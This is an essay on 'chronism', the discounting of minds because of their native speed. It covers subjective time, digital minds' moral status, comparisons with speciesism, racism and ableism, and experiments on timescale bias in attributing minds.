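# Chronism: unequal treatment of minds that run at different speeds

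## What chronism means

Chronism is a rare word for a possible kind of discrimination: treating a mind worse or discounting its interests, without a morally relevant reason, because its native timescale differs from one's own. A mind's native timescale is the pace at which it normally perceives, thinks and acts. This pace varies so little among humans that hardly anyone has had reason to think about it. The pace of other animals may differ from that of humans several times over, and the pace of digital minds (possible minds that would run on computer hardware) could differ by factors of thousands or more.

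Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), illustrate the difference with a falling coffee mug and an emulation, a digital mind made by scanning a particular brain and copying its working structure into software. Suppose that the emulation has experiences, sees through a video camera, and runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. When somebody drops a mug, the emulation watches it drift towards the floor while finishing the morning newspaper and sending a few emails. One second gives the emulation about 17 minutes of experience, so the roughly 0.4 seconds a real mug takes to fall from a table would give it nearly seven minutes.

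Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster a mind runs than a reference mind. This assumes that experience speeds up in step with computation, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do in their example. A factor below one describes a slower mind. At one thousandth of human speed, a mind experiences about 86 seconds in a day.

The definition of chronism covers attitudes as well as acts, following a model from the literature on speciesism, the unjustified disfavouring of beings outside a given species. The philosopher Oscar Horta imagines someone who, out of contempt, wants certain individuals to fare worse but never gets the chance to meet them. He counts this as discrimination, and he says the same of someone who sincerely opposes racism but hurts people with racist expressions without realising it. The second case is probably more relevant to chronism,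 because few people bear slow minds any ill will.

Some distinctions by speed are not chronism, however. Refusing to let a very slow mind land aircraft does not wrong it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is essential to practical intelligence, but only speed relative to the surroundings. *Mind and Baud Rate* (Suber, 1989) quotes the argument at length. If the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. In our world, that slowed intelligence would be, in Dennett's words, "worse than moronic". So a mind's speed can be a good reason to deny it a job, but this doesn't settle whether speed can ever be a good reason to care less about its pain.

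### Overlooking, mismeasuring and setting the tempo

An observer can fail to notice a mind because of its speed. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, in the podcast episode *What if our brains worked a trillion times faster?*, describes astronauts who land on a planet, find nothing but old tree-like growths, take measurements for a month and fly home. The growths are a society whose members live a trillion times more slowly than humans do. The astronauts' month is less than three millionths of a second for the inhabitants.

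It would be harsh to accuse those astronauts of discrimination, because they looked and had no evidence to go on. The charge fits better when an observer treats slowness itself as proof that there is no mind. The philosopher Alva Noë made this charge about plants in a passage that appears in The Dish's *Can Plants Think?* (2011). Noë wrote that plants reshape themselves in response to what they need, and that there is evidence their roots respond differently to other plants' roots than to their own. He therefore called it "prejudice" to accept only movement on human timescales as a sign of mind. His argument removes one bad reason for denying that plants have minds, but it doesn't give us reason to think they do.

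Suber worries about the same mistake in philosophers' thought experiments. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and Searle concludes that there is no understanding. Suber thinks much of the conclusion's appeal comes from how slow the room is compared with a brain. If speed makes no difference to whether a mind exists, that appeal is misleading. Suber gives examples on both sides of whether speed matters. A slow processor can run the same software and do the same work as a fast one, but a balloon shrinks when cooling slows the air molecules inside it. He asks the reader to imagine a brain whose signals are pennies that someone carries from pail to pail, and to say whether its mind would fade out or would be, as he put it in a later note, "just as sharp, only slower".

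Fast minds face a similar risk. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports experiments in which people credited more mind to things that moved at about human speed than to things that moved slower or faster. The paper calls this tendency timescale bias.

Someone may also recognise that an animal has a mind but measure its interests in clock time rather than in the time it experiences. The research organisation Rethink Priorities gives an example in its *Research summary: the subjective experience of time*. A zebra finch might experience the world in slow motion by human standards, while to a leatherback turtle it might appear sped up four times. If these differences are real, the finch suffers more than the turtle from a pain of the same intensity that lasts the same number of seconds. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests in *Welfare and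 Felt Duration* (2025) that people may underestimate the lifetime welfare of whole classes of animals because they measure those lives in clock time.

This error disadvantages fast minds. If anything, it favors slow minds, because they experience less than we do in an hour of clock time. Slow minds can still lose out if people carelessly overcorrect. An hour of agony for a mind running at one thousandth of human speed is still an hour in its own time, but it lasts about six weeks of clock time. Someone who observes it for one clock hour sees only 3.6 seconds of the agony and may conclude that little is happening.

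Chronism can also involve tempo. A person can fully accept that another mind exists and matters, and still make it live by a human timetable. Someone who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps the mug-watching emulation waiting for what it experiences as almost three hours. A court that allows thirty days to reply to a claim gives a mind running at one thousandth of human speed the equivalent of 43 minutes to read the papers and answer them. But to give that mind thirty days of its own time, the court would have to hold the case open for 82 years, by which point a human opponent would very likely be dead. Minds that share a world have to settle on some tempo, and a human tempo is chronist only where those who set it could have accommodated the others without unreasonable difficulty and didn't bother.

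### Four kinds of duration

Whether a clock is the wrong measure depends on what we mean by how long an experience lasts, and we can mean at least four different things.

Objective duration is how long something lasts by a clock that travels with the subject. A toothache that lasts from noon to 12:10 by the sufferer's wristwatch has an objective duration of ten minutes. The definition specifies a clock that travels with the subject because, under special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about how much time separates two events. But they will all agree, as Mogensen notes, on what the sufferer's idealised clock records.

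Subjective duration is how long something lasts in the experience of the mind undergoing it. A two-hour operation under deep anaesthesia lasts two hours for the surgeon but takes up no experienced time for the patient. The falling mug is the opposite case, with far more experienced time than clock time.

Felt duration is the conscious experience of time passing at some rate. Mogensen (2023) notes in the working-paper version of *Welfare and Felt Duration* that a dull meeting can drag even for someone who watches the clock throughout and always knows the time. The 2025 version includes the more dramatic case of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but to the student it seemed like five minutes.

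Judged duration is a belief or estimate about how much time has passed, and it can be wrong. Mogensen gives the example of a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both then and ever after, that it lasted no more than five. Her mistake makes her no better off. Some psychological evidence also suggests that how long people judge something to last can differ from how long it feels. People with depression tend to report that time passes slowly, but according to a 2015 review that Mogensen cites, their estimates of how long things last do not differ significantly from other people's.

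Bostrom and Yudkowsky advise against treating a meeting that drags or a car crash as a small-scale version of life as a fast emulation. A stimulant drug may make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, but the brain's basic computations probably run at close to their usual speed. The drugged brain jumps more quickly from thought to thought and spends less time on each. The drug changes the perception of time without changing the underlying rate of experience.

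Asking a fast mind whether time passes slowly for it wouldn't settle the matter either. Mogensen argues that time will seem neither fast nor slow to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way. An emulation that remembered being human would presumably be struck by how slowly the mug fell, but one that had always run at the same speed would find the mug's fall normal.

Which complaints of chronism are justified depends on these distinctions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state, without arguing for it, a principle that subjective duration is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters in itself. Mogensen maintains that no existing theory makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself to how well a life goes. If clock time is the right measure, people who measure a finch's pain in seconds are correct and discriminate against nobody. Other complaints would still hold, such as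 that of the slow litigant with 43 minutes to answer a lawsuit, because too little time to think is a disadvantage however pain is measured.

### Moral status, welfare and the weight of an interest

Even if speed matters, it need not matter to every moral question. Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrow a definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm, on which a being has moral status when it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so anyone may crush it without considering the rock itself. People often invoke moral status to explain how wrong a killing is. McMahan, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, gives two examples: one common argument about abortion assigns a foetus a lower status than a child, and most people think killing an animal is less serious than killing a person.

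Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. It changes from day to day, while moral status stays the same. For example, a migraine lowers a person's welfare without changing their moral status. Rethink Priorities (2020) treats capacity for welfare and moral status as separate subjects in its series on comparing animals.

The weight of a particular interest is also distinct from moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention the view that moral status has no degrees. Someone who holds this view can still save a human before a bird, on the grounds that the human has more at stake in going on living.

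Suppose a human and the thousandfold emulation both have an equally intense headache for one clock minute. Nothing in the case gives either of them a higher moral status. If subjective duration counts, the emulation has been in pain for nearly 17 hours, so its welfare has suffered more and it had a stronger interest in quick relief. Its interest in not being lied to may be no stronger than the human's. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a mind has higher moral status because it runs faster, or lower status because it runs slower. Speed could affect status only indirectly. If Suber's balloon is the right comparison and consciousness fades away below some critical speed, a slow enough system would have no experiences, and on views that tie moral status to experience, it would have no moral status.

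### The word and its neighbours

"Chronism" does not seem to have an established use in this sense. Related work appears under other names, such as timescale bias in psychology and the subjective rate of time in philosophy, and few of the researchers set out to describe a form of discrimination. Several better-known terms sound as if they might mean the same thing.

Chronism is different from chronocentrism, a word the sociologist Jib Fowles coined in 1974, in the journal *Futures*, for "the belief that one's own times are paramount". Chronocentrism concerns eras rather than the speed of minds. A chronocentric person thinks the present is better than the Middle Ages, but may be completely fair to a contemporary who thinks a thousand times faster.

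"Temporal chauvinism" comes closer. In *We are all temporal chauvinists now*, a post for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, Candy (2007) reports the phrase from Richard Clark, a farmer on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Clark complained that humans, who live seventy-odd years, measure time in solar years although many other species live on quite different timescales. Candy thinks several people have coined the phrase independently, and he goes on to use it for the short attention span of modern civilisation, which is a separate worry. Clark's version describes the habit of measuring other lives in human units, but it concerns lifespan, and a long-lived creature need not have a slow mind. A tortoise that lives for 150 years might experience each year at much the same rate as its keeper.

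Ageism is a related form of unequal treatment that people already recognise as discrimination. Age is how far through life someone is, while pace is how fast that life goes by. Everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, and *Age, Time, and Discrimination*, a law journal article, treats this inevitability as one of the things that set age apart from other traits. A rule that disadvantages twenty-year-olds will therefore affect most people at some point in their lives, but a fast mind may never become a slow one.

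Age limits would also work badly for minds of unusual speed. Gosseries observes in *Discrimination on the Basis of Chronological Age* that age sometimes serves as an imperfect but perhaps still relevant proxy for how much a person has already enjoyed of what life offers. This proxy works tolerably for humans because they all run at about the same speed. The thousandfold emulation would have eighteen years of experience within a week of starting up, but a voting age of eighteen clock years would make it wait 18,000 subjective years.

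The two prejudices may reinforce each other in ordinary life. Morewedge and his colleagues suggest that timescale bias could worsen discrimination against older people, who are already stereotyped as mentally deficient and tend to walk more slowly than the people around them.

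## Comparisons with racism, speciesism and ableism

The word "speciesism" began as an analogy. Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist at an Oxford hospital, thought of it in his bath in 1970 and put it into a 400-word leaflet that he passed around the city. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he felt that the liberation movements of the 1960s had ignored animals. He wanted people to compare prejudice against other species with the prejudices among humans that they already condemned. A complaint of chronism relies on the same kind of comparison, and it has three steps:

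1. A trait that makes no difference to a being's interests cannot justify giving those interests less weight.
2. The pace of a mind is such a trait.
3. So giving a mind's interests less weight because of its pace is unjustified, and that makes it discrimination.

The first step is hard to deny, although people disagree about how to read it. The second is false if subjective duration counts, because a mind's pace then changes how much it has at stake in an hour. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that equally strong interests deserve equal weight, whatever the pace of the minds that have them. The narrower claim implies that it is wrong to care less about a pain simply because a slow mind has it, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the pain.

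### Equal weight for equal interests

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) assume that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if there is some relevant difference between them. Otherwise, they think, ethics would be implausibly arbitrary. Under what they call the Difference Test, anyone who ranks one kind of being above another has to name the difference that justifies the ranking, and those who can't can be suspected of bias. A person who discounts slow minds can name a difference, but still has to explain why speed should matter.

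Thinking speed can't matter morally just because it is a talent. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer points out that humans differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, and he argues that equality never depended on their being alike. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make Newton lord over other people or their property. Quick thinking is one of the talents people admire in someone like Newton. If his whole intellect didn't entitle him to extra consideration, it's hard to see how speed alone could entitle a fast mind to it.

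Singer's principle is that like interests deserve equal weight, no matter whose they are. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has questioned what "like" means, and Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents the objection as a dilemma. If two interests are alike when they affect welfare equally, the principle conflicts with some common convictions. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other justly imprisoned for a horrible crime, and many people would think the innocent one's misery matters more. If two interests are instead alike when they match in every morally relevant respect, hardly anyone would object to the principle, but it can't show that species is irrelevant, because that was the point in dispute.

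The example of the prisoners does not support chronism. Guilt, need and kinship may be exceptions to equal weight, but a slow mind has done nothing to deserve its pain. The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, because repeating that like interests count alike does not refute someone who insists that pace itself is morally relevant.

Jaquet makes a different argument about species. He calls a property merely biological if a being has it because of having a body and it entails nothing about the being's mind, as with eye colour or foot size. He argues that people who reject unequal concern based on such properties should also reject it when it is based on species, since membership of *Homo sapiens* guarantees no particular psychology. This argument doesn't extend to pace, because how fast a mind thinks and perceives is a fact about the mind, and Jaquet's principle covers only beings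 that differ solely in their biology.

Jaquet imagines transplanting a twenty-year-old's mind into a ten-year-old's body, and he thinks the resulting person should have the right to drive and vote. The same reasoning applies to slow bodies. A woman whose illness limits her to speaking one word a minute, but who thinks at the usual speed, has a slow body and an ordinary mind. Someone who cares less about her because of her slow speech is reacting to a merely biological property. The same confusion can arise with machines. Clock rate is a property of a processor's hardware, and two processors with different clock rates can run a mind at the same pace if the slower one does more work per tick.

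### Where pace differs from skin colour

The main weakness in the comparison with racism is that a patient's speed, unlike skin colour, may affect how much the patient suffers. If a patient with a broken leg runs a thousand times faster than a human, each clock hour of waiting may contain six weeks of pain.

A doctor can treat patients of different races equally by ignoring race when she weighs their pain. She can ignore the speed of their minds in two conflicting ways, by giving equal weight to every clock hour of pain or to every experienced hour. Suppose a patient with a fast mind experiences six weeks of pain in one clock hour. If experienced time is what matters, a doctor who goes by the clock discounts that pain by 99.9 percent while sincerely believing that she treats everyone alike.

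Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an imaginary bank that answers a charge of racial discrimination by pointing out that its lending algorithm isn't given applicants' race. This defence fails because the algorithm may still reject black applicants by using a stand-in for race, such as past addresses in poor areas. A doctor's defence that she never looks at a patient's pace also fails, but for a different reason, because she needs to know it.

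How closely chronism resembles racism depends on whether subjective time or clock time is the right measure of how much an experience counts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state a principle that favours subjective time but don't argue for it, and Mogensen doubts that subjective time matters in itself. If clock time is the right measure, a mind's speed makes no difference to how much an hour of pain counts, and speed is much more like skin colour. The analogy with racism therefore works best if subjective time doesn't matter, which is awkward for anyone who complains of chronism and also wants fast minds' extra experience to count.

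Horta describes a test of impartiality in which we imagine having to live the lives of all animals, human and nonhuman, one after another, and consider whether we would want humans to put themselves first. The test bears on the choice between counting clock time and counting experienced time. Someone who also had to live one clock year as the emulation that runs a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years, and would hardly want others to count them as one. But the test assumes part of the answer, because it requires us to picture lives as stretches of experience to get through.

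Racists have also claimed that skin colour affects suffering, which is a reason for caution about the disanalogy. The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* reports that white scientists in the nineteenth century widely believed African Americans to be impervious to pain. Those scientists correctly thought that the capacity for pain matters but were wrong about who had it. The claim that slow minds suffer less per hour has the same form. It may be true, but it would be convenient for anyone who profits from keeping slow minds in bad conditions, and it needs far better evidence than those scientists had. It also concerns only suffering per clock hour. A mind at one thousandth of human speed may feel less pain in an hour, but an illness that runs its course at the mind's own pace could hurt as much in total as a human's.

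### What would make it discrimination

On Horta's account, discrimination is comparative and needn't involve harm. He gives the example of donors who send aid to both Europe and Africa, but send less to Africa because they think people with lighter skin matter more. Everyone who receives the aid benefits, yet the donors discriminate. Similarly, a company could spend money on the comfort of every digital mind it runs, but less on the slow ones because it thinks they matter less. It would then be guilty of chronism without having made anyone worse off.

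The definition of chronism, like Horta's definition of speciesism, covers only unfavourable treatment or consideration that is unjustified, so calling a policy chronist can't be an argument against it. Critics first have to show that the policy lacks a good justification.

Horta also regards people as speciesist if they disregard animals for lacking certain intellectual capacities, just as he would call someone sexist who discriminated against women for having less physical strength than men. By the same reasoning, people who disregard slow minds for being unable to hold a conversation would be chronist, even if they had nothing against slowness itself. A mind running at one thousandth of human speed may be able to hold a conversation, but it would need nearly three hours to give a reply that takes a human ten seconds.

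Horta thinks "sizeism", the worse treatment of small animals compared with large ones, can count as a form of speciesism. Size is a closer parallel to pace than species is, because both are matters of degree. Mogensen mentions small animals with high metabolisms among those that may differ from us in subjective time, so some of them may be neglected for both their size and their pace.

Ryder (2023), in *Speciesism and Painism*, calls speciesism an irrational prejudice that rests on irrelevant differences, including size, complexity and apparent lack of intelligence. What matters to him is pain, in a sense broad enough to take in fear and boredom. A given amount of pain in a robot matters as much as the same amount in a dog or a human. He estimates the amount with a simple formula:

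amount of pain = intensity × duration

Ryder doesn't say whether to measure duration in clock time or experienced time. Suppose that for one clock hour a human suffers at intensity 10 and an emulation running a thousand times faster suffers at intensity 1. In clock time, the human's pain totals 10 and the emulation's totals 1. In experienced time, the emulation's pain totals 1,000, a hundred times the human's, although the emulation has a mild headache and the human is in agony. Ryder wants us to attend first to whoever suffers most, and who that is depends on which measure we use. He calls the formula approximate, and this case suggests that it may be unreliable when durations vary so widely.

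In *The Making of a Discriminatory Ism*, Arandjelović proposes that racism, sexism, ageism and other isms all deny the value of a group's sentient experience, or deny the experience itself. He explicitly includes animals, extraterrestrials and artificial beings, so the definition can cover minds of unusual speed as it stands. He rejects definitions based on false beliefs about a group, because nobody's beliefs are entirely correct. He also rejects definitions based on a desire to dominate, because people compete for advantage in many ways and may use a racial insult simply as a weapon.

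This proposal is hard to apply to honest mistakes. Someone who sees a creature stay still for a month and concludes that it has no experiences has denied its experience, so the conclusion seems to count as an ism. But it is also a factual belief, and Arandjelović wants to exclude factual beliefs from the definition. He even holds that believing one race is less intelligent than another is not racist in itself, which many readers will see as a reason to reject the definition.

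Arandjelović's account of racism in boxing offers a better way to tell bias from error. White sporting society dismissed black boxers as cowardly and submissive, then attributed their victories to savagery when they began to win. Because the reasons changed whenever the evidence contradicted them, he concludes that they were never the real ones. A chronist might similarly say that a slow creature has no mind because it never responds, and then, when a researcher shows him decades of recorded responses, say that such slow responses don't count.

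### Two principles for artificial minds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles against discrimination that would protect artificial minds. Their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination is that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. They compare rejecting it to racism, because they think a mind's material matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination is the same, but for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Most people already accept this for humans, and don't think in vitro fertilisation, for example, lowers a child's moral status.

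Schwitzgebel and Garza support a similar conclusion with a step-by-step argument. If a tiny part of a person's brain is replaced with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way, and her relationships are undisturbed, she keeps her rights. She should still have them if such replacements continue until nothing biological remains.

As Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge, their principles don't settle how to count a fast mind's hours. Both principles apply to beings with the same functionality and experience, and a mind that can read a newspaper in the time a mug takes to fall does not function quite as a human does. Schwitzgebel and Garza's replacement parts likewise have to match the originals, which faster parts wouldn't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles also concern moral status rather than how much pain a mind can feel in an hour.

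We also can't settle the question simply by applying ordinary moral norms to artificial minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that subjective time hardly varies among humans, so people never had to specify whether those norms refer to clock time or subjective time. Everyone agrees that a day of pain is worse than an hour of it, but we all experience a day as about equally long. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation's four-year prison sentence should last four years by the clock or four years in its experience, a question that existing law does not readily answer.

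One could add a third principle, that a difference in pace alone doesn't change moral status. It gets some support from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. If it wouldn't, then speed doesn't turn one kind of mind into another, and people who base moral status on rationality have no reason to give the faster dog a higher status.

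### Favouring minds of one's own speed

Parents favour their own children without thinking that those children have a higher moral status than others. The philosopher Baruch Brody has suggested that humans may favour humans over laboratory animals in the same way. Sebo examines this suggestion in *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research*. He uses "discounting" to mean a permissible policy of giving some interests less weight in one's own decisions, and contrasts it with discrimination, which is impermissible. Brody concedes that nobody can explain, from an impersonal point of view, why human interests should count for more, but he thinks there may be a reason why they should count for more to humans.

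A human could try the same defence for favouring minds that run at human speed. However, giving less weight to a slow mind's pain is a discount only when equal amounts of pain get unequal weight. If experienced time is what matters, a mind running at one thousandth of human speed experiences 3.6 seconds of pain in a clock hour, so giving that hour the weight of 3.6 seconds is not a discount.

Sebo finds that none of the standard justifications for discounting supports giving less weight to research animals. Some of these justifications are stronger when applied to differences in speed. One is that we can do more good if we each look after those we are best placed to help. If a human takes two minutes to answer an emergency call, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human experiences a wait of 33 hours, so other fast minds would make better rescuers. But Sebo points out that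 research animals can't take care of one another, and that the people who bred them are responsible for that. Emulations would be in the same position if a company controlled the hardware they ran on.

Another justification is that we may favour the worse off. After one week of clock time, the emulation has lived through nineteen years. If those years were good, a person might reasonably help a slower mind first.

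The complaint that equal concern would be too demanding is weaker. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin write that a digital mind could conceivably have many lifetimes of experience in hours of clock time, so full concern for a few such minds might leave little for anyone else. Sebo answers a parallel complaint about research animals by saying that we shouldn't create them in the first place, and this applies equally to digital minds that nobody has built yet. He also allows that doubt about a being's sentience might justify giving it less weight, as perhaps with invertebrates. If a very slow system were given less weight for this reason, it would be because the evidence of its sentience was weak, and its weight should increase as that evidence improves.

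Brody seems to rely mainly on shared histories and relationships, which people have with particular individuals, and a friendship doesn't end because one of the friends slows down. Sebo notes that the discount rates philosophers tend to accept in other cases are much closer to 2 percent than to 98 percent. If experienced time is the right measure, using clock time to measure the pain of an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human would discount that pain by 99.9 percent. Sebo also argues that even a justified discount would at most let us help one group before another, not harm one group to benefit the other.

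### Ableism and extra time

Equal concern can require different treatment. In Singer's example, concern for American children requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only leaving them with other pigs where there is enough food and room to run. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise warn that human norms will not always suit digital minds. For differences of pace among humans, the most useful comparison is with disability and with ableism, which is discrimination against disabled people.

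A student whose disability slows her reading or writing may get extra time in examinations, commonly 25 percent in Britain. The examiners want to know what she has learned, and a fixed limit would partly measure how fast she reads and writes. If speed is the skill they are testing, as with simultaneous interpreters, extra time would defeat the purpose.

Disabled people have developed a broader idea called "crip time", from a reclaimed form of the insult "cripple". *Slow(ed) Scholarship*, by Kaufman, Chennault and Molana, quotes the scholar Alison Kafer, who uses the term for both slower movement and "ableist barriers over which one has little to no control". A wheelchair user might arrive late because she moves slowly, or because the lift is broken. In later work Kafer also uses crip time to describe how people resist normal expectations about time.

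Kaufman and her co-authors, three academics who face disabling conditions, distinguish between being slowed and choosing to go slowly. They blame much of the slowing on universities, which set fixed timetables for earning a permanent post and are slow to arrange the accommodations disabled staff request. They also object that accommodations address one person's hardship at a time and leave the harmful arrangements in place. They add that not all conditions make people slower, citing research in which autistic people solved problems up to 40 percent faster than others.

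In cases of chronism, slowness is often a mismatch between a person and a schedule that someone else set. A longer deadline, for example, would solve the problem for a slow litigant who has 43 minutes to answer a lawsuit. But reform can't remove a mismatch with something whose speed nobody sets, such as a spreading fire.

The comparison with disability has limits. A dyslexic student who needs longer to finish a paper reads and writes more slowly, but she presumably experiences time in the exam hall at about the same rate as everyone else. The differences between minds that run at different speeds can also be much larger. A mind at one thousandth of human speed would need 125 days to sit a three-hour paper. An emulation at a thousand times human speed would have 125 days of its own time to think during those three hours, and examiners would have to stop it after 10.8 seconds to give it the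 same thinking time as a human. Disability accommodations add time for people who need it and don't take time from quick candidates, but fairness might require both when the differences are this large.

### The defence of speciesism

Many philosophers defend some priority for humans, and a chronist might try to use their arguments. The Prindle Institute article distinguishes two positions. An "Empirical Speciesist" holds that being human is associated with some other feature that matters, such as enhanced sentience. A "Categorical Speciesist" holds that being human matters in itself. The article contrasts both with typical racism, which rests on a false and unjustified factual belief. The empirical speciesist's factual belief may be true, and the categorical speciesist doesn't need one.

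An empirical chronist would believe that a mind's speed correlates with something morally relevant. One such belief is that slow minds have less experience per clock hour. This may well be right, and giving them less weight per hour on that basis would only account for that difference. The experiments on timescale bias give some reason to distrust the intuition behind another such belief, that slow things have no minds.

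Categorical chronism is harder to defend. The Prindle Institute article describes a thought experiment in which someone's friends and family change overnight. A racist whose family woke up with brown skin would probably not treat them differently, which suggests that he never thought skin colour mattered in itself. Most people would treat relatives differently if those relatives woke up as cockroaches, with cockroach minds. Suppose instead that a man's sister wakes up running at a tenth of her old speed. He would have to wait for her answers, and perhaps do her driving, but it's hard to believe he would care less about whether she was in pain. By this test, speed, like skin colour, doesn't matter in itself. The cockroach example also supports speciesism less than it seems to, because it changes the family's minds as well as their species.

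Appeals to human fellowship don't help the chronist much. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that being "of human born" is a strong reason for giving someone the same status as other humans. A slowed human was still born to humans. Kagan's view, as Jaquet describes it, gives greater weight to beings that are or could have been rational and self-conscious. This would protect slow minds well, because even a mind too slow to count as rational in practice could have run faster.

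*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (Director 2020) lists more than twenty philosophers as speciesists, including Scanlon. Director defends speciesists against the charge of prejudice, without defending speciesism itself. He takes prejudice to involve irrationality, disregard for evidence and bad intentions. He argues that some speciesists are as able, well informed and sincere as their opponents, and that opponents who recognise this can't consistently call them prejudiced.

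Director says his argument assumes only that irrationality, disregard for evidence and bad intentions are sufficient for prejudice, but it also needs them to be necessary, and an able and sincere person may still be biased without knowing it. Even if the argument succeeds, it protects only some chronist views from the charge of prejudice. Informed philosophers disagree about whether experienced time or clock time counts, so by Director's standard neither side need be prejudiced. But there doesn't seem to be a comparable group who think that equal pains matter less in slow minds.

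Chappell, in *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, defends the value of animals through an ethics of love and attention. She thinks detached reasoning about discrimination is the wrong place to start, and would rather not make the charge at all. Her approach suits slow minds in one respect, because paying attention to them would take unusual patience. A biologist who filmed a slow creature for a year and played the film back in an hour might notice signs of a mind that they would miss on daily visits. They could notice these signs before anyone had decided whether ignoring the creature was a prejudice.

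## Experiments on pace and the attribution of mind

People who agree that a being's pace doesn't affect its worth could still treat slow and fast beings unfairly, because they don't think such beings have much of a mind. In 2007, Morewedge and colleagues published four studies of timescale bias, the tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed. Some of the studies are much better evidence than others.

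### Four studies of timescale bias

The researchers first surveyed 240 people in three groups, two of students and one of pedestrians in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between them, they judged 22 targets, including humans, lions, houseflies, sloths, vines and rocks. For each target, they marked one 115-millimetre line to show how much it appeared to have a mind and another to show how fast it moved. The researchers then calculated the gap between each person's speed rating for a target and their speed rating for humans. The larger this gap, the less mind people attributed to the target, with average correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups.

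Rocks and plants strengthen those correlations, since they hardly move and few people think they have minds. Morewedge and his colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only targets with brains. Mind ratings rose with speed and then fell. A curve of that shape accounted for 37 percent of the differences between species, while a straight line accounted for 6 percent. Brain weight didn't predict the ratings. But a survey can't show that speed was the cause. Dogs and horses move at roughly our pace, but they also resemble us in other ways, and people know them well.

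To vary speed itself, the researchers showed 63 students nine films of things they were unlikely to have opinions about: laboratory robots, a rectangle following a circle, and plastic figures animated frame by frame. Each student watched three films in slow motion, three at roughly the tempo of a human walk and three sped up, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each target seemed. Ratings were highest at the middle speed. Beliefs about particular targets can't explain this, because different students saw the same target at different speeds. Speed accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in ratings. However, changing a film's speed also changes how smooth it looks and how long it lasts. The slow films averaged 88 seconds and the fast ones three seconds, which left little time to judge the target.

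In the next study, 49 students watched films of three real pedestrians on a street. The first pedestrian walked at about 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres a second, depending on the student. The middle speed is normal for a city of Cambridge's size. The students rated the first pedestrian before they saw the others, and those who had seen a normal walker gave higher ratings than those who had seen a slow or fast one, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing one walker with the next. The films were unaltered, so jerky motion couldn't be responsible either. But the slow walkers were still on screen for about four times as long as the fast ones.

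One experiment used a cartoon to separate relative speed from absolute speed. It showed 94 students a 35-second film of a purple blob that oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob did the same things at the same speed in every version, but the people in the background walked dogs, jogged and smoked at the blob's tempo, at a third of it, or at 3.3 times that tempo, depending on the group. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people around it moved at its own tempo. The blob's absolute speed, its time on screen and how easily viewers could follow it don't explain this difference, because they were the same for all three groups. This result is the main reason to think that the attribution of mind depends on speed relative to nearby humans.

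The result is weak, given how much rests on it. The pattern accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in ratings. The p-value was about .05, and recalculating it from the published test statistic gives roughly .053, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The background figures may also have failed to change how fast the blob seemed. When 32 other people rated the figures' speed on a seven-point scale, the averages were 2.7 for the slowed version, 3.9 for the matched version and 4.1 for the speeded-up version. If viewers hardly noticed that the background people had sped up, it's doubtful that the blob looked slow beside them.

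The studies also differed in which extreme of speed led students to see the least mind. It was the fastest speed for robots and animations, but the slowest for pedestrians. Morewedge and his colleagues suspect that this difference reflects the speeds they chose.

Research on whether moving things look alive offers some independent evidence that apparent speed depends on the observer. Szego (2009) found that people who read only English judged an object moving from left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving at the same speed from right to left. People who also read a language written from right to left showed no such bias. Szego found no sharp boundary between the speeds at which objects look alive and those at which they don't, so a creature that slowed down might look less alive gradually instead of suddenly seeming dead. Looking alive is not the same as seeming to have a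 mind, though, since people can think a tree is alive without crediting it with thoughts.

### Prediction, imitation and the observer's own pace

Morewedge and his colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. One is that people attribute minds when doing so helps them predict what something will do. Guessing the intentions of an animal too fast to catch or escape is of little use, and a fixed rule such as "play dead" would work better. A very slow animal is easy to outmanoeuvre whatever it intends. Attributing a mind is most useful at speeds between these extremes, where knowing what the other animal wants can decide who gets the food.

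Their other explanation is imitation. People learn by copying, and they can more easily copy an action done at a speed their own bodies can manage. Seeing a purpose behind the action also helps them copy it.

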